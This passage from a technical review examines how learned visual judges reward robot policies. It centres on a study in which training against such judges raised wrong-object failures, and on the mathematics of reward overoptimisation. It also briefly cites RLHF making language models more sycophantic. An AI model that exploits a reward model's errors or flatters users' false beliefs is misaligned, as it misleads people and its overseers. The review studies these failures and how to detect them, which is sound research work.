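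On three LIBERO suites, this raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 91.8 to 99.2 percent and π0's from 93.4 to 97.2 percent. So with a reliable reward, reinforcement learning can remove nearly all the failures that remain on these tasks after imitation learning.

### Adding a judge to the simulator

*VLA-RL* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains OpenVLA with PPO. The reward at each step is the sum of the simulator's success reward and a learned reward for intermediate steps.

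The learned reward comes from a VLM fine-tuned on successful executions. A program splits each execution wherever the gripper opens or closes noticeably. Within each segment, it finds the moments when the gripper almost stops moving and labels the actions leading up to them as positive. Neither the gripper's opening and closing nor its near-stops show whether the robot is holding the right object, so the VLM rewards movements that resemble a finished step. The simulator still determines whether the execution succeeded.

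Average success on LIBERO rose from 76.5 percent after imitation to 81.0 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for GRAPE's preference training. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA's success rose from 84.7 percent to 85.8 percent with the simulator reward alone, and to 90.2 percent when the learned reward was added. Most of the gain on this suite seems to come from the learned reward. But each figure comes from 500 test runs, so the 4.4-point difference between the two reward setups has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points.

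Other settings affected the success rate as much as the judge did. Making the policy's sampling less random also lowered the rate to 85.8 percent, because the attempts became too similar. When Lu and colleagues let an untrained critic guide the policy from the start, the rate fell to 80.0 percent, below its starting level.

### Replacing the simulator's reward with a judge

*Large Reward Models* makes a more direct comparison by replacing the simulator's reward with the judge's and keeping everything else the same. The team fine-tuned three judges from Qwen3-VL-8B on time-based labels. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one classifies the task as complete or incomplete, and one compares the current image with an earlier one.

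The policy, π0.5, had already been trained by imitation. PPO then trained it for about 768,000 simulated steps on ManiSkill3, a benchmark that was not in the judges' training data. The judge scored only every tenth step, and the steps in between reused its last score. The table gives the success rate after training with each reward.

| Reward during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
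| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned judge, progress | 58.9% |
| Fine-tuned judge, completion | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned judge, comparison | 56.6% |
| Sum of the three fine-tuned judges | 55.3% |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL, progress | 54.4% |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL, completion | 57.6% |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL, comparison | 53.3% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

The best judge's reward improved the policy about two-thirds as much as the simulator's reward did. Five of the ten judge-based rewards left the policy worse than before training. The differences are small, however. Each row comes from one training run, and results varied by 1 to 3 points between test runs, so rows with similar results could easily change order.

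The fine-tuned progress judge's estimate came within 0.2 of the time-based label in only half of cases. The judge could still improve the policy, probably because learning requires only that better states tend to score higher. In a separate check on executions by the starting policy, the judge's scores separated good states from bad ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

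Speed also limits the choice of judge. A progress query took about 0.4 seconds, while a comparison took about 7 seconds because the model wrote out its reasoning. Querying progress twice as often didn't help, perhaps because the robot's situation hardly changes in five steps.

EVOLVE-VLA also uses estimated task progress as its reward. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* identifies EVOLVE-VLA as the work closest to its own method, which continues reinforcement learning after the policy is deployed. A simulator's success check would rarely be available then, so such methods need another source of reward.

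### The judge as the only reward on a real robot

The policy in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) started with random actions and learned only from the judge's rewards, without demonstrations or success labels.

The judge SOLE-R1 is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B. At each step, it receives the instruction, the first image, recent images and its own previous estimate. It writes a short description of what has changed, then a progress score from −100 to 100. The program clips and scales this score to get the reward.

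Reversed videos can't show some kinds of failure, so the team created these in simulation by interrupting demonstrations with random actions, which made the robot miss or drop objects. The team calculated the correct progress from the simulator's distances between gripper, object and goal. For real videos, it had to rely on reversal and time-based labels. After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge generated several answers to each question, and answers with scores closer to the label received more reward. GRPO then made the higher-reward answers more likely.

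The tests covered 40 tasks in four simulated environments and on a real arm. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 as the judge succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Policies trained with Robometer or RoboReward almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks. The policies began with random actions, which makes this a harder test than improving a trained policy, because the judge must give useful scores to very poor attempts, and these are rare in most judges' training data.

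On the real arm, the tasks included picking up a can, opening a drawer and inserting a pipe. Each attempt lasted 20 one-second steps, and a person reset the scene afterwards. The robot carried out about 1,500 actions per hour for up to two hours, or at most about 150 attempts per task. SOLE-R1 took about one second per image, compared with about nine seconds for GPT-5, whose runs lasted up to five hours.

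These experiments show that a robot can learn simple skills from a visual judge's rewards alone, but they provide less evidence about VLAs. The policies were small networks trained from scratch. Each real task had a single training run and about ten test attempts, and an attempt counted as a success if the robot met the condition even briefly. In the one test that steered a pretrained VLA, success on a cluttered simulated task rose from 2 percent to a median of 12 percent. The robot trials with RoboReward and Robometer, which also steered pretrained policies, produced much larger gains on easier tasks.

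### Rewards computed in a world model

Practice on a real robot is slow and can damage the robot or its surroundings. Some systems therefore let the policy practise in a world model. A world model doesn't store object positions, so the reward has to come from the images it generates.

Li and colleagues avoid using a judge altogether. Their world model generates one video from the policy's actions and another from the demonstrator's actions, beginning with the same image. The reward is higher the more alike the two videos are:

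$$R=-\sum_{t}\left[\lambda_1\,\text{L1}(\hat{o}_t,o^*_t)+\lambda_2\,\text{LPIPS}(\hat{o}_t,o^*_t)\right]$$

$\hat{o}_t$ is a frame from the policy's video and $o^*_t$ is the matching frame from the demonstrator's. L1 is the average difference between pixels, and LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, not divided by the standard deviation.

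After 400 training steps, average success on LIBERO rose from 86.6 to 91.1 percent. Rewarding similarity between the actions themselves, without a world model, added only 1.1 points. Generating the demonstrator's video too worked better than using the real recording, because both videos then have the same visual flaws.

The paper's "verified" reward measures only resemblance to a demonstration, so a robot that grasps the carrot from the other side would lose reward even if it puts the carrot in the bowl. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations limit what the policy can learn and suggest a learned reward model as a possible improvement.

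In *WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the policy proposes several actions at selected moments, mostly around grasping and handling an object. The world model generates a short video of what would follow each action, and the reward model scores it. The policy trains only on the proposed actions, not on the later ones in the generated videos.

The reward model isn't a VLM. It is an image network with three outputs: progress $p$, confidence $c$ and completion $q$. The reward for a generated future is

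$$R=\sum_j c_j\,[p_j-p_{j-1}]^{+}-0.2\sum_j[p_{j-1}-p_j]^{+}+2\max_j q_j$$

$[x]^{+}$ means only positive changes count, up to 0.2 per frame. The first term rewards gains in progress, with less weight where the model's estimate is uncertain. The second penalises drops in progress, and the third rewards the frame that looks most complete. Because the third term takes a maximum, a single frame that wrongly looks complete is enough to earn that reward.

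The program also generates every future twice and discards the group if the rewards are nearly equal, if the ranking changes between the two versions, or if the rewards vary too much. This removes many of the cases in which GRPO would amplify noise.

On five simulated tasks, average success rose from 49.7 to 59.5 percent for π0 and from 52.3 to 60.2 percent for π0.5. On a real robot, π0 improved from 60 to 77.5 percent over four tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

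The reward's design had a large effect. On a subset of three tasks, π0's success rate started at 57.8 percent and reached 68.3 percent with the full reward, but training with progress alone or completion alone produced 57.3 percent. Generating futures in the world model at 138 moments instead of 28 took over four times the computing time and lowered success to 60.4 percent, possibly because the policy's options differed little at many of those moments.

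### Value estimates with human labels

RECAP, the recipe Amin and colleagues used for π∗0.6, also trains a model to assess the robot, but people still supply the success label. RECAP turns this label into the reward described earlier, which subtracts 1 for each step.

A value network built on a VLM then learns to predict the return from the current images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, its output is roughly minus the number of steps left. Suppose the value rises from −120 to −60 over 50 steps. The robot has used 50 steps to get 60 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage of those actions is $-50-60+120=+10$. If the value had risen only to −90, the advantage would be −20.

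The policy learns from all the data by imitation, but its input includes a short text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot runs, the program supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that had this label in training. This approach needs no probability ratios, which makes it convenient for flow-matching policies.

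The value network can still credit the wrong part of an execution, for example by marking a poor grasp as positive. But when a failure looks like a success, the person labelling it will still mark it as a failure if they notice. Using a VLM for the labelling instead would save that person's time but bring back the false positives.

### Filtering and weighting recorded attempts

A judge can also improve a policy by scoring a fixed set of recorded attempts. The policy then imitates the high-scoring attempts more than the low-scoring ones, so the scores are not rewards in the sense used so far.

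In the real-robot experiment in *Large Reward Models*, the team recorded 60 attempts by the starting policy at each of four tasks. The judge scored up to ten frames from each attempt, and the average of the three highest scores became the attempt's score. The program duplicated the best attempts, cut good but incomplete ones shortly after their highest score, and discarded the rest. With the fine-tuned judge, the gains in success ranged from 12 points for stacking a can on a cube to 80 points for pulling out a tissue.

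These gains are larger than those from PPO in the same study, although the tasks differ. The method is also less risky. If the filter accepts 40 attempts and 10 are failures, a quarter of the training data is bad, but the policy cannot go on to produce more failures of the kind the judge accepts. Repeating the cycle with new recordings makes this possible again.

A poor enough filter can still harm training, as Ma and colleagues found with Gemini's success verdicts. Even a perfect filter can only select from what the policy already does. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on those of its own attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful. It performed worse than when fine-tuned on their recovery data, and it failed to generalise to new tasks.

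### What dense rewards add, and what they risk

A sparse reward helps only after the policy has succeeded at least once. If a policy succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts, 85 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and the policy will learn nothing from them. With a dense reward, it can still learn from such a group. When Schroeder and colleagues tested a pretrained VLA, steering it with a sparse reward failed completely.

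But a dense reward gives the judge more chances to be wrong. In a 100-step execution with a query at every tenth step, the judge returns ten scores instead of one. If each score has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, about 40 percent of executions will contain at least one wrong reward. Random errors partly cancel over many executions, unlike consistent errors such as the rise with elapsed time that Liang and colleagues found in many judges' scores.

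The ManiSkill3 results fit this trade-off. With the fine-tuned judges, progress scores worked better than yes-or-no completion. With the untuned model, progress scores made the policy slightly worse, while completion improved it. The differences are within the noise, so this is weak evidence.

How the program converts progress into reward matters too. If the reward at every step is the progress score and the execution ends when the carrot is in the bowl, the best policy is never to finish. A robot that holds the carrot above the bowl at a progress of 0.8 for 50 steps collects a total reward of 40, while one that lets go immediately collects 1. Schroeder and colleagues also use the score itself as the reward, but their real-robot attempts always last 20 steps, so a robot collects the most reward by finishing early and staying at full progress for the remaining steps.

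Paying for changes in progress removes the incentive to hover. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the state, called the potential, which could be a judge's progress score. Potential-based shaping adds the following term to the task's own reward:

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

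Over a whole execution, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted sum of the additions is

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential depends only on the state, stays fixed during training and is set to 0 at the end of every execution, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. No action can change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

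For example, let $\gamma=1$ and the task's own reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot grasps the carrot (potential 0.4), lifts it over the bowl (0.7) and drops it on the table, which the judge mistakenly scores 1.0. The shaping rewards are +0.4, +0.3 and +0.3, followed by −1.0 when the execution ends. They add up to 0, so the total reward for the failure is still 0. The judge's mistake may slow learning, but it can't make the failure worth more than a success.

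The reward in WISE doesn't have this property, because it counts gains almost fully but losses at only a fifth of their size. With full confidence, a gain of 0.1 followed by a loss of 0.1 earns $0.10-0.02=0.08$. The generated futures are short, which limits how often this can happen.

The guarantee has practical limits:

- It protects the best policy for the reward $r_t$, so there has to be a correct $r_t$. If the judge is the only source of reward and its potential is 0 at the end, every execution from the same start earns the same total and the policy learns nothing about the task. Keeping the final score solves this, but then a false positive at the end counts in full.
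- Shaping does nothing for GRPO when the method uses only the total reward of each execution. All executions in a group share a starting state, so the shift disappears when the program subtracts the average. Shaping can help methods such as PPO that assign credit to individual steps.
- A judge that uses earlier frames or its own previous score, as SOLE-R1 does, can give different scores to the same state. The proof then applies only if the "state" includes that history.

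Schroeder and colleagues tried potential-based shaping and found that the plain score worked well enough.

### Whether simulators make visual judges unnecessary

The simulator's reward outperformed every judge in the ManiSkill3 comparison, and Xiao and colleagues reached 99 percent on LIBERO suites with a simple success check. These results could be a reason for laboratories to put their effort into simulation instead of judges.

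In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues for this kind of future. Language models first improved by imitating text, then became more reliable through reinforcement learning in environments that score their answers. Vedder thinks robot learning is still in the imitation stage and that having people correct the robot on every new task won't scale. Vedder is highly confident that the winning approach will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which engineers reproduce real situations in a conventional simulator, train the policy there and return it to the robot. A conventional simulator stores the state of every object, so a policy trained this way would hardly need a visual judge for its rewards.

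The argument is strongest for rigid objects and clear goals, such as a peg in a hole. Someone still has to build every scene, and a success condition for folded laundry is hard to write. Li and colleagues add that training in simulation often takes millions of interactions and that policies perform worse when moved to the real world. If the policy then needs more practice on the real robot, the simulator's stored state is no longer available, so a person, extra sensors or a visual judge has to supply the reward.

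Vedder's prediction also depends heavily on the word "traditional". Learned world models can reproduce a real kitchen from video without anyone building it by hand, but they output only images. If they replace conventional simulators, training in simulation will need visual rewards as well.

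## What policies learn when they are optimised against a judge

In the familiar kind of reward hacking, the judge's reward rises but the policy still can't do the task, which anyone tracking the success rate would notice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a case in which a policy exploited the false positives of an untuned VLM. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a kind that is easier to miss, in which the policies got better at the task but also performed the action on the wrong object more often.

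### Two tasks and two frozen judges

In the main task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An execution succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. A failed execution is a "wrong-object failure" if the upper drawer ends more than 20 millimetres further open than it began. The remaining failures are "other failures", and most of them achieve very little. In the second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, stands nearby.

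The policies are diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. The VLA π0 generates actions in a similar way, but these policies are not VLAs, and each handles a single task. PPO adjusted all 252 million weights of the part that produces the movements, over 40 rounds of 126 executions each.

The reward came once, at the end of each execution. In most training runs, it was Robometer's probability of success at the last of eight frames. Other runs used RoboReward 8B or, as a control, the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The judges' weights stayed frozen. The team then ran each policy 512 times on the drawer task and classified the outcomes from the simulator's state, which the judges never receive.

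### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

The initial policy, trained only by imitation, succeeded in 17.2 percent of executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table shows the change in percentage points after further training.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
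| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs raised both numbers. The rate of wrong-object failures differed by 9.2 points between Robometer and the simulator reward, with a 95 percent margin of error of 3.8, and three further runs with each reward gave a similar result. Everything else was the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

The published recipe subtracts a penalty for every step, adds Robometer's progress score, and stops adding up the reward once the probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer executions, the probability passed this threshold in 89 percent of wrong-object failures but only 73 percent of successes, and it did so about 59 steps earlier, on average, in the wrong-object failures. A policy could therefore receive more reward for opening the wrong drawer than the right one.

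With a second starting policy, whose earlier training had already involved both judges, further training mostly replaced feeble attempts with purposeful ones, some of which targeted the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues compared the same test cases before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 failures that did not involve the wrong object became successes, and another 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

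The team then ran policies from the first experiment on a real Franka arm, without further training and with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3 percent of trials with the initial policy, 24.2 percent after training on Robometer and 10.0 percent after training on the simulator reward. Success rates were 10.8, 17.5 and 20.0 percent, respectively. After Robometer training, the increase in wrong-object failures is clear despite wide margins of error, but the increase in success could be due to chance.

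### Why the judge looks accurate

Before using a judge as a reward, engineers commonly check whether it separates successes from failures. Robometer passes this check on the initial policy's drawer executions, where it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.850). But when the only failures counted were those involving the wrong object, the figure was 53.9 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

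The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, against which Robometer scored 0.914:

$$0.850\approx\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914$$

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. There are so many easy failures that the overall figure doesn't show how well the judge handles the difficult ones.

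Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer had missed by having it score the same videos with other instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does distinguish between kinds of task. But with "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer scored higher (0.75) than videos of it opening the top one (0.60). RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin.

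This result is surprising because Robometer had earlier avoided wrong-object errors that RoboReward made. In the bowl-moving trials of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, RoboReward produced 45 false positives and 6 true positives, whereas Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives. The two results may differ because a bowl looks different from the objects around it, whereas a cabinet's drawers differ mainly in position.

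Robometer's training included videos paired with instructions for other tasks, but in most of these pairs the video and the instruction probably differ in more than the object's position. The judge can therefore reject them without working out which drawer the user meant. Luo and colleagues recommend training on the same action applied to another object in the scene, and Xu and colleagues already create wrong-object images for Robo-Dopamine 2.0. Some judges don't share this weakness. Judges trained to grade partial outcomes and individual steps did well in RoboValue when Liu and colleagues kept the videos fixed and changed the requested goal.

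### Which outcomes training makes more common

The second common check, whether success rises during training, fails to reveal the problem for a different reason. It follows from the objective behind GRAPE's loss, the expected reward minus $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is now the initial policy (a symbol, not the robot model). A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets it chase the reward. As in GRAPE's derivation, the best solution multiplies each execution's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales:

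$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The policy $\pi_\beta$ maximises the objective, which can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

Now group the executions into classes, such as successes and wrong-object failures. If class $c$ had probability $p_0(c)$ at the start, its new probability is

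$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, which gives

$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the class's mean reward and $\bar r$ is the mean over all executions. Under weak optimisation, then, a class grows exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it doesn't score higher than success.

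On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The overall mean was 0.32, which puts other failures at about 0.18. Treating the reward as constant within each class, with $\beta=0.5$, gives:

| Outcome | Before | Reward | $e^{r/0.5}$ | Before × $e^{r/0.5}$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
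| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while other failures become less common. The robot opens the wrong drawer far more often, even though the judge ranks the three classes in the right order.

For a more exact prediction, Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 individual executions and chose $\beta$ to match the reward gain from training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, compared with actual average rises of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. For some other rewards, it predicted the correct direction but about twice the actual gain in success. Reweighting can only redistribute probability among the policy's existing behaviours, while training a neural network also produces new ones.

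The same rule applies to language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with a user's false belief. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of their test prompts, public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections. Sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

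### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best solution but not how training approaches it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses that process for policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, in a simplified model with a single input. In the model's simplest case, the push towards an outcome equals its current probability times its advantage.

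This favours common outcomes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 percent of executions and opens the wrong drawer in 30 percent, with the same Robometer scores as before and a mean reward of 0.33. If we treat each class as one outcome, the push towards success is $0.05\times 0.31\approx 0.015$, and the push towards the wrong drawer is $0.30\times 0.28\approx 0.083$. The push towards the wrong drawer is more than five times as large, even though its score is lower.

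The analysis also finds that an error usually does little harm if the outcome still scores below the initial average, as when a feeble attempt gets 0.18 instead of 0, or if the policy almost never produces that outcome. Ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, so it is a weak guide to the results of training. In experiments with language models, Shang and colleagues typically predicted those results better by weighting errors by their harm, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

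### When success falls

As $\beta$ shrinks, the highest scores matter more than the averages. For the second starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a higher mean score than successes (0.70 against 0.63). The next table applies the same simplified calculation to both starting policies, with the percentages of successes and wrong-object failures in each cell.

| $\beta$ | First policy | Second policy |
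|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 and 14 | 23 and 17 |
| 0.5 | 30 and 23 | 36 and 30 |
| 0.1 | 61 and 37 | 40 and 59 |
| 0.02 | 85 and 15 | 4 and 96 |

With weak optimisation, the two policies change similarly. With strong optimisation, the first policy mostly learns the task, because successes score slightly higher. The second learns to open the wrong drawer, and its success rate rises at first and then collapses. The figures for small $\beta$ are only illustrative, because real scores vary within each class and the highest scores then determine the outcome. Luo and colleagues collected executions from the second policy and the policies trained from it, and 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

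An outcome can take over even if it is very rare at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Initial probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average quality starts at 0.74. At $\beta=0.05$, the formula raises it to 0.86, mostly by moving probability from B to A. At $\beta=0.005$, output C receives 69 percent of the probability and average quality drops to 0.55.

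Luo and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where the policy's weights stayed fixed and training only changed which of 24 noise sequences it received. In two GRPO runs with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 executions, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Robometer's mean score roughly doubled in both runs. With the simulator reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes, so the task was learnable.

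A rise followed by a fall is the classic pattern of overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. As the trained model's KL divergence from its starting point increased, the gold reward first rose with the square root of that divergence and then declined.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point can prevent the collapse, but it doesn't stop the first kind of damage. In the drawer runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures grew with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed their growth. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that even with a KL penalty for moving away from the original policy, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original if the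 reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. Robometer's score can't exceed 1, so its errors have no such tail, but they still do damage because they consistently favour one type of failure.

### A prediction made before training

The rule requires only the initial policy's executions and their scores, so it can be tested in advance. Luo and colleagues tested it on the stacking task, where the right comparison is less obvious. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When the team swapped the red cube and the near-red decoy, the policy still tended to pick up whichever cube was in the usual place. Stacking the decoy therefore replaces stacking the target, so the relevant comparison is between the scores of these two outcomes.

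Robometer gave higher scores to stacks built with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The rule therefore predicted that training would favour whichever cube stood there, the near-red decoy or the target. In a third set-up, the decoy in the second position was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer could easily distinguish blue from red, and the policy had to choose the same position for both decoys, so the combined scores favoured the target.

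| Position of the target | Decoy | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the last two set-ups, training on Robometer also raised task success to 88 and 84 percent. So training a policy on the same frozen judge can work well or badly depending on where the objects are placed, and accuracy averaged over many scenes would not show this.

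### Checking a judge before training

The rule leads to a check that an engineer can run before any training:

1. Run the initial policy on a set of test cases.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Run the judge on all of them to get their scores.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to produce more of them.

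On the drawer task, wrong-object failures are compared with all executions, and they scored 0.61, well above the mean of 0.32. On the stacking task, they are compared with successful stacks. The check also produces a warning on videos from the real arm, where wrong-object failures scored 0.59 and the mean was 0.10.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and it was right each time. It gave a warning for five of them, and the team made seven of the nine predictions before training. In the restricted drawer experiments with Robometer, the gap between a class's score and the mean correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10.

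The check takes 120 to 512 labelled executions, while one training run takes 5,040. Without a simulator, a person can label the executions for the check by watching videos. But somebody has to decide beforehand which kind of failure to look for, and the initial policy has to produce enough examples to estimate a mean. Somebody also has to work out which executions compete. On the stacking task, this required analysing how the policy chose its cube. The check predicts a direction but not an amount, and it is exact only for weak optimisation. The nine combinations come from only two tasks.

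### Removing credit for moving the wrong object

One fix is to hide from the judge any changes to objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each execution, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns those objects to their starting positions and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the robot has pulled open the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in the same place but the drawer in its original position.

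With these images, the mean score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator reward. In the stacking set-up that had gone wrong, three runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the ordinary Robometer policies but had 10.8 percent wrong-object failures, down from 24.2 percent.

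To check that moving the objects back was responsible, the team also re-rendered the images without changing anything. Three stacking runs with those images each ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 executions. A simpler repair, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. The initial policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule reduced the successes to 25.

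Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" also needs no simulator. This made the ranking worse, because Robometer gives successes a high score under either instruction.

Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it does need a simulator that stores every object's position. An engineer can often use those positions to compute success directly, and on the drawer task the simulator's own reward worked just as well. Re-rendering is therefore most useful where a success condition is hard to write but the unnamed objects are easy to list. It also assumes that the robot doesn't have to move those objects. If a robot has to lift a lid to reach a carrot, rendering the lid back in place would produce impossible images. Re-rendering would not change the judge's score for other mistakes, such as putting the right object in the wrong place.

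### What this means for vision-language-action models

Luo and colleagues did not train a VLA. Their formula depends only on how often the initial policy produces each outcome and how the judge scores it, so the formula should also apply to a VLA trained with the same kind of objective. Whether it would predict the VLA's results equally well is an open question.

Some VLAs go to the location they learned in training even when the named object is somewhere else, and a judge that gives credit for handling the wrong object would reinforce this habit. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on familiar instructions after swapping the named object with another. Five of them closed the gripper almost exclusively where the named object had been during training, which was now the location of the other object. The sixth, π0.5, reached the named object in only 42 of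 200 attempts. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT still went to the location used in the scene's original task.

Two experiments with a steered π0 show that a judge's rewards can be wrong for a VLA as well. In the bowl trials, training on RoboReward's scores raised the success rate even though most of its positive verdicts were false, so the rise was not evidence that the rewards were correct. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) also trained π0 with Robometer's progress score plus a human success label, and its success rate at stacking cups fell from 45 to 5 percent, with 20 trials for each figure. On a recorded example of that task, Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. A check only for wrong-object failures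 would not have revealed this error.

A VLA also learns many instructions with one set of weights. The stacking experiment with two decoys suggests that this could help or hurt, because the policy followed the judge's combined preference over both decoys rather than its preference for each one. Training on varied scenes might cancel a judge's preference for a particular position, but it would not cancel a mistake the judge makes in most scenes, such as ignoring which of several similar objects the user named.

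## Ways to limit a judge's errors during training

Early in training, a policy usually fails far more often than it succeeds, so even a judge that rarely accepts a failure can reward more failures than successes. Suppose a judge recognises 90 percent of successes and accepts 10 percent of failures. The table shows what it would reward in 1,000 executions by a weak policy and by a better one.

| | 5% true success | 50% true success |
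|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 500 |
| Successes rewarded | 45 | 450 |
| Failures | 950 | 500 |
| Failures rewarded | 95 | 50 |
| Real successes among rewarded executions | 45 of 140 (32%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |

With $p$ as the true success rate, the share in the last row is

$$\frac{p\times\text{TPR}}{p\times\text{TPR}+(1-p)\times\text{FPR}}$$

For the weak policy, recognising every success would raise this share only from 32 to 34 percent. Accepting 1 percent of failures instead of 10 would raise it to 83 percent. Several remedies therefore try to reduce false positives, even if the judge misses more successes.

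The damage also depends on which failures the judge accepts. If it accepts a random tenth of them, failures receive an average reward of 0.10, below the overall mean of 0.14, so training still makes them less common. But if the judge instead accepts every execution in which the carrot lands behind the bowl, and no other failures, training can make that failure more common. If such executions make up 9.5 percent of the total, the overall mean is still 0.14, but each receives a reward of 1.0, more than the average of 0.9 for real successes. The re-rendered images used by Luo and colleagues remove the reward for one such type, wrong-object failures, but they require a simulator.

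### Rewriting the judge's instruction

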